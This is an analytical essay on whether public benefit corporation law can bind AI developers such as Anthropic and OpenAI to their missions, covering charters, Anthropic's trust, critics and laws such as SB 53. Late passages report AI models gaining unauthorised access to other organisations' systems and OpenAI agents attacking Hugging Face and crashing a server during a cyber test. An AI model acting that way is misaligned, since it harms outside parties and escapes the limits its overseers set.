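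The most serious flaw in any regulator limited to PBCs is that companies can choose not to be PBCs. Google and Meta could release new models without the regulator's permission, while Anthropic and OpenAI would have to wait for it. The stricter the regulator became, the more a developer would gain by giving up PBC status, which xAI has already done.

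## Can the mission be made binding and hard to abandon?

A company can stop being a PBC and keep the same owners, staff and products. Under section 242 of Delaware's corporation law, the board proposes a charter amendment, and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it. The company can change its stated benefit the same way. Unless its charter set stricter requirements, a developer committed to "the long-term benefit of humanity" could switch to promoting the productivity of office workers and remain a PBC.

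### How Delaware made leaving easier

The 2013 Act let a PBC drop its status or change its stated benefit only if holders of two-thirds of each class of shares agreed, including classes that normally had no vote. In 2015 the legislature reduced this to two-thirds of the stock entitled to vote. In 2020 it removed the two-thirds requirement, in the same bill that tightened the rule on who can sue. States that follow the Model Act still generally require two-thirds of each class.

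The lower threshold probably encouraged companies to become PBCs, because investors more readily accept a status the company can later drop. But it removed a protection that would now be very important. Under the 2013 rule, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have vetoed the company's exit from PBC status even without a veto right in the charter, because the Trust holds the only Class T share.

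Stockholders cannot start the process themselves, because the board must propose the amendment first. Directors must still meet the balancing requirement when they decide whether to propose it, though the safe harbour would protect them if they were informed and disinterested. A company can also abandon its mission by merging into an ordinary corporation, converting into a company governed by another state's law, or selling its models to a buyer that never adopted the mission. A charter that protects the mission has to cover all of these routes.

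Elon Musk's xAI shows how quietly a private company can give up benefit corporation status. It began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. In August 2025 CNBC reported that, according to Nevada's records, xAI had ended that status by 9 May 2024, about ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. It did not resume the status when it merged with the social network X in 2025. Some later articles still call xAI a PBC, but they may have copied older coverage, so the state records are better evidence.

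A higher voting threshold might not have stopped xAI from giving up its public benefit status, since a dominant founder can often collect two-thirds of the votes as easily as half. A requirement to give public notice or get an official's consent would have been a bigger obstacle. A listed company such as Anthropic could not give up the status as quietly, because it would have to send its stockholders a public document explaining the vote.

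### Three strengths of duty

A duty that is hard to remove does little if it is weak. Suppose again that a safety team wants three more months to test a profitable model. The table gives three clauses a developer could put in its charter and what each would mean for the board in that case.

| Strength of duty | Example of a clause | What the board could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the mission | "The directors shall balance AI safety, the interests of people the company affects and the stockholders' financial interests." | Delay or release, provided it considered all three |
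| Put it first on some decisions | "If the safety team warns in writing that a model could cause serious harm, the directors shall consider only AI safety in deciding whether to release it." | Delay, unless it honestly believed that a release would be better for safety |
| Put it first always | "In every decision, the directors shall put AI safety ahead of the stockholders' financial interests." | The same, and it would also have to put safety first when it set budgets and launch dates |

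OpenAI's charter already has a rule of the middle kind for safety and security issues. Such a rule needs a clear trigger, and a written warning works better than an undefined phrase because a judge can tell whether a warning exists. Managers could discourage staff from writing warnings, so the rule should also protect the people who write them.

However, the rule applies late. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes a chief executive facing a delay after the company has promised customers delivery and reserved computing capacity. By then the company has made most of the decisions that make waiting expensive. The best argument for a duty to always put the mission first is that it would apply to those decisions too.

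That duty would be harder to adopt in a Delaware PBC, because a judge might find that a clause permanently ranking stockholders' interests last conflicts with the balancing requirement. Limited liability companies have more freedom, because their founding agreements can change or remove managers' duties. OpenAI's business used this form when it put its mission ahead of profit. A company with such a rule might struggle to raise money, and critics could challenge even routine spending as contrary to the mission.

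Both of the stronger clauses leave room for the argument that a less careful competitor will release a similar model anyway. A charter could forbid directors to rely on that argument, or require them to get someone else's approval first. Anthropic's safety policy takes the second approach. According to Sharma, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other companies' AI poses anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. That is a good safeguard, but it would be more secure in the charter, because a company can change its own policy much more easily than its charter.

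### What a charter can already do

Delaware lets a company make its mission considerably stronger than the statute does by default.

**Making directors liable.** Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance does not normally count as disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation, but a charter can provide otherwise. A developer's charter could state that "a failure to satisfy the balancing requirement is a breach of the duty of loyalty." Directors who neglected the mission might then have to pay damages.

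Directors would seldom pay much in damages, because the safe harbour in section 365(b) has no similar exception for charters and would still protect directors who were informed and disinterested. Damages in a derivative suit also compensate the company for its losses, and a reckless release that made money might not cause any. The clause would help more with injunctions, because directors who face a serious risk of personal liability cannot easily block a derivative suit. However, it might lead good candidates to refuse to join the board.

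**Requiring a larger vote.** A charter can require two-thirds or more of the votes to change the mission, and section 242 then prevents any smaller vote from repealing that requirement. How much this helps depends on who holds the votes. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the general vote. If its charter required only a simple majority, the founders could approve a change alone once the board had proposed it. If it required two-thirds, they would also need about a third of the remaining votes, some of which would come from their own ordinary shares.

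A company can use its charter to create a class with a single share, give that share to a trust or charity, and require the holder's consent before the company changes its mission, merges or moves to another state. This veto is easier to use than a power to appoint directors, because the holder only has to refuse, whereas a body that appoints directors must find suitable people and hope they stand firm.

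None of these tools prevents a company from abandoning its mission if everyone whose consent the charter requires agrees. The public has no say unless someone with a vote chooses to represent it.

### What only a statute could do

A legislature can stop a company from giving up a legal form that commits it to a mission, even when all of its owners agree. Britain does this with community interest companies, which can become charities or dissolve but cannot turn themselves into ordinary companies.

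Making the mission impossible to change would be risky for an AI developer, because a mission that seemed wise in 2021 may look mistaken in 2040. Anthropic has already changed the wording of its stated benefit once, apparently without harm. A better rule would let a large PBC drop its commitments only with the consent of a court or public official. The company would have to show that the change served its stated benefit, or that other protections would replace the ones it was giving up. The rule would also have to cover mergers, moves to other states and sales of the company's main models.

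Existing investors would object that they had bought shares in a company that was free to give up its PBC status. But section 394 of Delaware's corporation law makes later amendments part of every company's charter, so the legislature could apply a new restriction to existing PBCs. It could repeal that restriction just as easily. The requirement it enacted in 2013 for a two-thirds vote to give up PBC status lasted only seven years. A charter that requires an independent trust's consent might well last longer than a statute that companies are lobbying to repeal.

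### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic went public with five classes of common stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains how they work.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
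| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, with one share | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with one share | No | Elects a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The founders' majority does not shrink when Anthropic issues more shares. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Unlike the trustees, the founders have a large financial stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the sale price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings but will keep their voting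 majority after doing so.

According to Ortutay, the trust directly elects three of the board's seven directors, and the general vote, which the founders control, elects another three. The trust nominates the seventh director but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Accounts of the listing often give the trust four seats, but neither the trust nor the founders can choose the seventh director alone.

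A company listed on Nasdaq normally needs independent directors on its nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from this rule. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the committee, which gives her a say over the trust's most important appointment.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the charter in force shortly before the listing. One of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. If the remaining six directors split evenly, the chief executive could generally break the tie. By not filling the seat, the trust had weakened its own position without any stockholder needing to outvote it.

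The trust's power to intervene is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If the chief executive wanted to release a model despite the safety team's memo, the trustees could normally advise against it and replace the three directors they elect directly. Those directors would still need a fourth vote to stop the release. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

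Much depends on who the trustees are. The trust has five positions, of which four were filled when Anthropic listed:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Anthropic chose the original trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and must notify the nominating committee before making an appointment. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes law professor Kevin Frazier, who called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks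 the trust still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That criticism seems fair, as none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. But they mostly have to judge people rather than models, and they have plenty of experience with that.

The trust should become more powerful as the founders leave. When their Class F share disappears, ordinary stockholders will control the general vote. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor could not replace all the directors at once. According to KSL, Anthropic has also planned for losing the Class T share. Even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

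### Can anyone overrule or sue the trustees?

Anthropic designed the trust so that stockholders could overrule it. The company's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. They called this "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders. The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful and the company gained experience with the trust.

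Critics objected that Anthropic had not published the details. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that the company had never shown that the trust could act against stockholders' wishes. In October 2026 loops still could not find the override in the charter, and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Anthropic filed that agreement with its S-1 later that month, making its terms public.

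Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that, under the new share structure, the founders can use the failsafe to overrule the trust if the employees support them. Outside investors have much less power, because all the Class A shares together carry less than half of the general vote and Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock. The lawyers described the failsafe in 2023 as a protection for stockholders, but it now looks more like a protection for the people who run the company.

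Suing the trustees is even harder than outvoting them. The trust serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue. Delaware classes this kind of trust as noncharitable, so an attorney general probably could not use charity law to supervise it either. Sharma reports that the agreement lets outside stockholders sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the case. If Class A stock makes up about two-thirds of a company worth $1.5 trillion, 10% of it is worth around $100 billion, whereas a stockholder needs only $2 million in shares to sue Anthropic's directors over the balancing requirement.

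The company, the trustees and the holder of the Class F share each have a separate right to enforce the agreement. They might well use it against trustees who were too strict with Anthropic, but the company and its founders seem much less likely to sue trustees for being too lenient. Only a dissenting trustee would have both the right and an obvious reason to do so, so the agreement protects Anthropic from overly strict trustees better than it protects the public from lenient ones.

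### Could mission guardians make things worse?

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter argue that bodies like the trust can harm both investors and the mission. They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". Gioino (2026) reports their argument and an interview with Fried in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades. In 2021 the independent board announced that it would not renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee. Several US states sold Unilever investments worth almost $1 billion in total. Unilever's shares fell 8% in a week and by more than a fifth over six months.

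In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the board had wanted. The company later separated from its ice cream business. Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians cost investors billions and defeated their own purpose.

The decision did backfire, but the share price is weak evidence of how much it cost. The dispute with Ben & Jerry's cannot explain the whole loss, because Unilever also warned investors about rising costs in the week of the announcement, and its shares fell sharply in January 2022 after news of its attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business.

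The independent board could obstruct Unilever but did not control it, so Unilever could work around the board. That may be a reason not to have guardians, or equally a reason to give them enough power to enforce their decisions. The board had lasted for about twenty years before the crisis, and any good it did quietly in that time is hard to measure.

Fried and Reiter's other main case is OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Fried argues that the directors who thought Altman could not lead a safe OpenAI ended up with him in charge, no safety-minded members on the board and fewer safety researchers.

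This is a serious warning about how a guardian can lose, but it is not a clear example of a guardian acting on its mission. The board said at the time that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety. An ordinary board might also dismiss a chief executive it did not trust, and its employees might also revolt.

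The nonprofit's control of OpenAI gave two attorneys general their leverage over the 2025 restructuring. A fair assessment of whether the guardians harmed the mission should count that benefit as well as the failed dismissal in 2023.

Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because a supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. Fried calls this a kill switch and expects it to make the trustees back off before they go too far. But the kill switch reduces the Ben & Jerry's risk by making the mission easier to override. A trust that backs off whenever investors strongly object does not bind the company on the decisions where investors have the most to lose.

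Fried was speaking in June 2026, before Anthropic published its new share structure. If Mowshowitz is right about who can overrule the trust, the trustees have more reason to fear the founders and employees than outside investors. At OpenAI, the chief executive and staff defeated the board with Microsoft's help. Anthropic has given much the same coalition a formal way to overrule the trust. That might make a crisis more orderly, but it would not improve the trust's chance of winning.

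### Does formal power amount to real power?

Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, is sceptical of these structures for a broader reason. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* sets two tests for structures that empower "alignment stewards", Weiss's term for the outsiders who are supposed to protect the public. The structures must change what a company does, and they must not drive away so much money and talent that society loses more than it gains. Weiss thinks the best-known examples struggle with both tests.

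For Weiss, the main problem is that control of the board is only one kind of control. A start-up also depends on whoever supplies its money, computing power and expertise. Even stewards who care only about the public may give in to these suppliers if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's crisis is strong evidence for this, because the nonprofit's legal control was never in doubt but gave it little power once the employees were ready to leave.

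Anthropic's suppliers could exert similar pressure. Zinner reports that Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft, five of the seven companies that bought stock privately alongside the public offering, already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Suppliers also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner adds that this does not show any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

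Anthropic's finances give some idea of how strong the pressure would be. The company has about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the year from the end of September 2026, or almost $18 billion a quarter. It expected to raise about $117 billion from the share sales after fees. It could therefore pay those bills during a three-month delay to one model, especially as its existing models would still bring in revenue. Investors might be furious, but the trustees would not have to choose between safety and the company's survival. A two-year delay could force that choice, because Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in commitments over the longer term.

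Sharma proposes that boards test this before approving a launch by asking the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay. This is a sensible, inexpensive way to deal with part of Weiss's objection. A charter could require the company to keep enough cash for such a delay, so that the people with the power to stop a release could use it without the company running out of money.

Weiss also distinguishes between conflicts of interest and a lack of competence. Trustees with no shares have less reason to favour profit, but they may also know less than the founders about what a model can do. Under the terms that Morley and colleagues described in 2023, Anthropic's trustees could request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, though the company could withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. This access helps only if the trustees know what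 to ask for, so a few permanent technical staff employed by the trust instead of the company would probably help the trust more than another distinguished trustee.

Weiss is just as doubtful about limits on investors' profits, which OpenAI used until 2025. Large technology companies often invest to gain early access to technology or win customers for their own products, so a cap on returns may hardly affect them. A cap could even hurt the mission by making investors more cautious about the company's finances. Investors who cannot share in a large future gain have less reason to accept lower profits now for the sake of stricter safety standards.

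The argument about money and talent has held up less well. Anthropic raised nearly $120 billion in its public and private share sales, including about $2 billion for existing stockholders, even though it told investors that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of votes. Its trust and public mission did not deter them. Weiss could reply that Anthropic is exceptional and that most start-ups have to accept the terms investors want. Fried and Reiter note that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left OpenAI to found their own companies, did not adopt similar guardians. But founders may prefer not to share control, so these choices do not show that investors would have refused to fund the companies if they had adopted guardians.

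## Is benefit corporation law the right tool for governing AI developers?

Not For Private Gain reports that by September 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A stricter duty for PBCs would not have applied to Meta, an ordinary corporation, although its models posed the same kind of danger to outsiders.

### The case for leaving the law alone

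A company chooses to become a PBC and can later stop being one. If Delaware made the duty stricter, the change would affect Anthropic and OpenAI because they had promised to serve the public, but it would not affect Alphabet or Meta. The corporate law professor Ann Lipton says in Cyprus Mail's *Why OpenAI plans transition to public benefit corporation* (2025) that the only reason to choose the form is "the declaration to the public". If she is right, companies gain little from the form except reputation, and a modest increase in legal risk might outweigh that benefit.

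The present law protects boards that want to be careful well. A reform that drove their companies out of the benefit corporation form would do real damage, because those boards would lose this protection and the reform's new duty would not apply to them.

There is little direct evidence that stricter duties make companies give up benefit status or reincorporate in another state. xAI dropped its benefit status and Tesla left Delaware, but neither was escaping a stricter mission duty. A developer's staff can also move from a PBC to an ordinary corporation without any vote. In March 2024, Microsoft, an ordinary corporation, hired the founders and most of the employees of Inflection AI, which had chosen PBC status.

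OpenAI's safety policies are better evidence of how companies react when their promises become enforceable. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most powerful AI models, lets the state seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. OpenAI already had a safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published another, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and with a code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

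Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with its newer Frontier Governance Framework and found the newer one weaker. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to work with outside evaluators and to stop developing a model once it reaches a critical level of capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research. The Frontier Governance Framework leaves out the commitment to stop and provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders.

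OpenAI promised less in the document that carries a penalty, as many lawyers would advise a client to do. The Preparedness Framework also remains in effect, and OpenAI paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached the critical level for cyberattacks. But a PBC facing a stricter duty could respond similarly, without leaving Delaware, by making its stated benefit vaguer.

European experience is more encouraging, since thousands of British and French companies have accepted outside checks on their missions. But most are small and the authorities seldom act, so their experience is weak evidence about how a trillion-dollar developer would react to strict supervision.

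Another objection is that the form reassures people who ought to be worried. *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (Marquis, 2025) calls it "ethics-washing" that lets AI companies avoid closer oversight. Marquis, a management professor at Cambridge, still wants states to strengthen the form, with measurable goals tied to bonuses and an ethics officer who can halt a product. One of the essay's examples of a misbehaving PBC is xAI, which had given up its benefit status more than a year earlier. This error makes xAI a poor example of how PBC law works, though it suggests that a company can still be thought of as a PBC long after it has dropped the legal duty.

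State legislation has weakened the claim that PBC status keeps regulators away. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI (the most capable models), according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 makes no exception for PBCs.

The voluntary nature of PBC status is therefore a strong argument against heavy duties that a company can escape with an ordinary vote, but a much weaker one against better reporting, which costs a large company little. Companies that intend to keep their promises may gain from reform, because people have more reason to believe an enforceable promise.

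### Has legal form changed how AI companies behave?

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published a study by Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada. Lévesque compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have similar missions but different legal structures, to see whether structure affected their conduct.

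Lévesque concludes that it did not make enough of one. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a summary released two weeks earlier, states that structures meant to balance commercial and wider responsibilities "cannot withstand financial pressure", and predicts that stock market listings will make this worse. The explanation is that AI is expensive, so developers must keep raising money from people who expect a return.

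Comparing three companies can support only part of this argument. They differ in age, leadership, products and wealth as well as legal form, so differences or similarities in their conduct could have many causes. Alphabet can fund Google DeepMind from its advertising profits, so if DeepMind still behaves like the other two, competition may explain more of their conduct than the need to raise money does.

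Pressure from investors has also varied widely. Lévesque cites figures showing that OpenAI's net loss in 2024 was 134% of its revenue. Anthropic's operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion, or about 4% of its $33.2 billion revenue. Anthropic still needs money for its very large computing commitments, but it depends less on new investors to cover its daily costs than OpenAI did in 2024.

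OpenAI's history makes a better comparison, since its basic mission stayed the same while its legal form changed twice. But OpenAI also launched ChatGPT in those years and grew from a research laboratory into a very large business, so its conduct would probably have become more commercial under any legal form.

The public record is also one-sided, because outsiders see the models a company releases but seldom hear about those it delays. The two formal delays at OpenAI, for instance, came to light only through a lawsuit. A study of public conduct could easily miss the occasions when a governance structure worked.

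Lévesque's finding that corporate structure alone does not force a company to pursue its mission fits the evidence well, including Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Lévesque's broadest claim, that the companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest", goes too far. Anthropic refused the department's contract and accepted the government's retaliation, which is hard to describe as choosing money, even if the refusal also impressed some customers.

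It also leaves open how a company would behave if reform created a general mission duty that outsiders could enforce, because none of the three companies had one.

Lévesque's suggestions for holding the companies to their commitments include shareholder activism and the stricter disclosure duties of listed companies. Activism costs much less than a lawsuit because investors can question the board in public without proving a breach of duty. But at Anthropic, outside investors cannot outvote the founders, so activists can embarrass or persuade the directors but not replace them.

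### What a stricter mission duty would miss

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appeared on the legal blog network LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that Delaware designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, and so it protects directors who give up some profit for that purpose. Goldblatt contends that OpenAI already had a mission and adopted the form to make profit legitimate, so the same protection now covers directors who give up some of the mission for profit.

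This argument is persuasive about OpenAI's ordinary business decisions, though the agreements with the attorneys general bar its directors from considering profit in decisions on safety. The argument applies less well to Anthropic, which has been a PBC since it was founded. Goldblatt also objects that exculpation "immunizes" the decisions that most need policing. This overstates the problem, because exculpation does not rule out an injunction.

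Goldblatt thinks even a stricter PBC regime would not address the most important risks, which are steady commercial pressure, government compulsion, and executives who act without consulting anyone.

Steady commercial pressure can weaken a developer's commitment to its mission without producing a decision that a stockholder could easily challenge. Suppose a developer gives its safety team twelve weeks to test one model, ten for the next and eight for the one after that, each time because customers are waiting. Nobody overrules a warning, and the directors may never vote on the shorter schedule. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, calls this gradual loss of purpose "amoral drift", a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. It suggests that AI companies may have concentrated on weakening shareholders when others around the company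 pose a bigger threat.

Goldblatt is probably correct that a better right to sue would not stop such drift. Better reporting might, because an annual table of testing times would show the trend even if no single change seemed important enough for a board meeting.

**Government compulsion.** Goldblatt's main test is the February 2026 confrontation with the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). OpenAI had the most elaborate mission governance of any leading developer but did not visibly resist the government's demands. Anthropic, which had less elaborate governance but a leader willing to risk the business, resisted. Goldblatt concludes that the leaders' conviction made the difference, not the corporate form.

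That reading of the two cases is plausible, but other readings could also fit. OpenAI's leaders argued that cooperating with the government was good for humanity, so they may have followed their convictions too. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether its Safety and Security Committee reviewed the contract. If the committee reviewed and approved it, OpenAI's governance worked as designed and led to a different decision from Anthropic's. If nobody consulted the committee, its powers may be too narrow, and OpenAI could broaden them.

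Conviction is also harder to separate from corporate structure than Goldblatt suggests, because directors choose the chief executive and Anthropic's trust chooses some of the directors. PBC law gave Anthropic's board another lawful reason to accept losing the contract, although an ordinary board could probably have justified refusal by citing the company's reputation.

More regulation would not solve this problem, and some kinds could make it worse. If a federal agency could block a company's next model, an angry administration could easily use that power to punish a refusal. Independent directors who can lawfully put the mission ahead of a government customer offer only modest protection, but that protection doesn't depend on the government restraining itself.

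A chief executive who launches a model without telling the board can bypass any duty that applies only to directors. Delaware law allows claims against executives, but those come after the launch. Whistleblower protection is more likely to help in time, because employees at such a company usually know about a launch before the directors do. SB 53 protects employees who report certain serious dangers, whether or not they work for a PBC.

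Goldblatt concludes that governance structure cannot prevent failures but can make them visible and costly, and so give legislators a basis for federal rules. This supports the case for stricter reporting more than the case for more lawsuits.

### Laws that apply to every developer

SB 53 and the EU AI Act apply to a developer because of its models and size, so a company cannot avoid either law by amending its charter.

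SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any significant change. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

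The EU AI Act goes further for the most powerful general-purpose models. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it.

| Law | Who enforces it | Main sanction | What it leaves out |
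|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Harms below its threshold for catastrophe; whether the company's framework is ambitious enough |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale | Purely military uses; how a company shares the gains from AI |
| Delaware's balancing requirement | Stockholders above the ownership threshold | Usually an order to reconsider | Decisions that never reach the board |

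SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, would hardly affect Anthropic, which took in that much about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. A 3% fine under the EU's rules would come to $1.3 billion on a full year's revenue at the same rate, about $44 billion. SB 53 is still easier to enforce than the balancing requirement, because the state can compare a company's conduct with the company's own written framework and does not have to own shares or get past the safe harbour.

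SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that helped thousands of fraudsters steal small sums would probably fall outside it. A PBC's directors would still have to consider the victims. They would also have to consider the public when deciding whether to sell to a military, lobby against a safety bill or make a medical model affordable in poor countries, and neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act settles those questions.

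Supporters of both approaches therefore argue that regulation should set a minimum and a mission duty should guide decisions that no rule anticipated. Andrew Kassoy, a co-founder of B Lab, made part of this argument in ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist*, shortly after Elon Musk first sued OpenAI. He wrote that even a well-run government would struggle to make and enforce rules fast enough to keep up with AI developers.

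Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June, weeks before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server they were using to talk to each other. OpenAI patched it and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. A legislature could hardly have written a rule for this in advance, so someone at OpenAI had to judge whether continuing was worth the risk. A duty to consider only the mission would have pointed towards stopping.

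But that duty binds directors, and employees made these decisions. The duty would have helped only if the directors had turned it into instructions for staff, such as a rule to halt any test in which agents leave their assigned environment. The EU AI Act might not have covered these decisions either, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A company could argue over how far that exemption extends when a test harms someone outside, so a regulator could not be sure of winning.

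Regulation can make the mission duty easier to enforce. If Google and Meta have to meet the same minimum standard as a PBC, it is harder for the PBC's directors to claim that a delay would only help a careless competitor. Incident reports could also give stockholders grounds to demand a company's records. Directors who knowingly break SB 53 cannot rely on exculpation.

The mission duty could also improve regulation, because SB 53 lets each developer write the framework that the state enforces. A board that takes its mission seriously should write a demanding framework. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework suggests that a company might not do so when nobody can enforce the mission.

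### Requiring the form, or its duties, of every large developer

Kassoy proposed requiring every AI company to be a PBC, which would remove the advantage of giving up that status. His preferred version included a trust that held a class of shares or voting control and had to use it in the public interest. Kassoy's organisation, B Lab, promotes benefit corporations, so the proposal served its cause, but he accepted that PBC status would not be enough without shareholders willing to enforce it.

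Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee in Michigan's 2026 US Senate race, adopted a much stronger version. His campaign's *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026) would require all frontier AI developers to become PBCs and would have the public appoint or elect a majority of their directors. Roth (2026) reports that El-Sayed wants to regulate these companies like public utilities, with partial public ownership (*El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI*).

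El-Sayed's plan contains two incompatible standards. It describes public benefit corporations (PBCs) as legally bound to balance the public interest against profit, but would also require that they never sacrifice public safety for profit. A judge could not apply both standards to a release that was profitable and slightly dangerous. The publicly chosen majority of directors would matter more than either standard, because PBC law gives directors so much freedom. That majority would also give politicians influence over whether a company accepted a military contract.

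In October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington proposed federal charters for AI companies instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and that charters would need renewal every ten years. Companies would have a duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm, which is stricter than a benefit corporation's duty to balance competing interests. Their boards would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

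Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) states that these duties would come on top of existing law. Companies that did not comply would have to shut down. The proposal is not yet a bill. Its most worrying feature is the role of Congress, because members could hold up a charter for reasons unrelated to safety, and a company would know years in advance whose approval it needed.

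Jayapal's framework does not define an "AI company", and any compulsory scheme would have trouble applying the term to Google. Google's parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising. If the duty covered all of Alphabet, its directors would have to weigh the public interest in every decision about search and video. If it covered only Google DeepMind, Alphabet would still own the subsidiary and choose its directors. Jayapal and El-Sayed would both separate AI developers from the large technology companies, a far bigger change than a new duty for directors.

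Compulsory PBC status would achieve little under Delaware's present rules. If Alphabet had to become a PBC, its directors would have to consider the people its models affect, but the safe harbour would protect almost any balance they struck. They would therefore gain discretion without becoming accountable to anyone new.

Some critics would abandon the for-profit form. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests converting the core AI laboratories into not-for-profit organisations under collective ownership, and says there is a strong argument for nationalising AI development or moving it to an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. This would remove the investors whose returns compete with the mission, but a government would presumably have to pay them enormous compensation.

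A narrower law could impose particular duties on every large developer without changing its legal form. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has published a similar proposal to regulate large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. Congress could require any developer above a certain size to get an outside evaluation before releasing a model that its safety team had warned against in writing. It could also require the board to record its reasons, and let a public agency enforce both rules.

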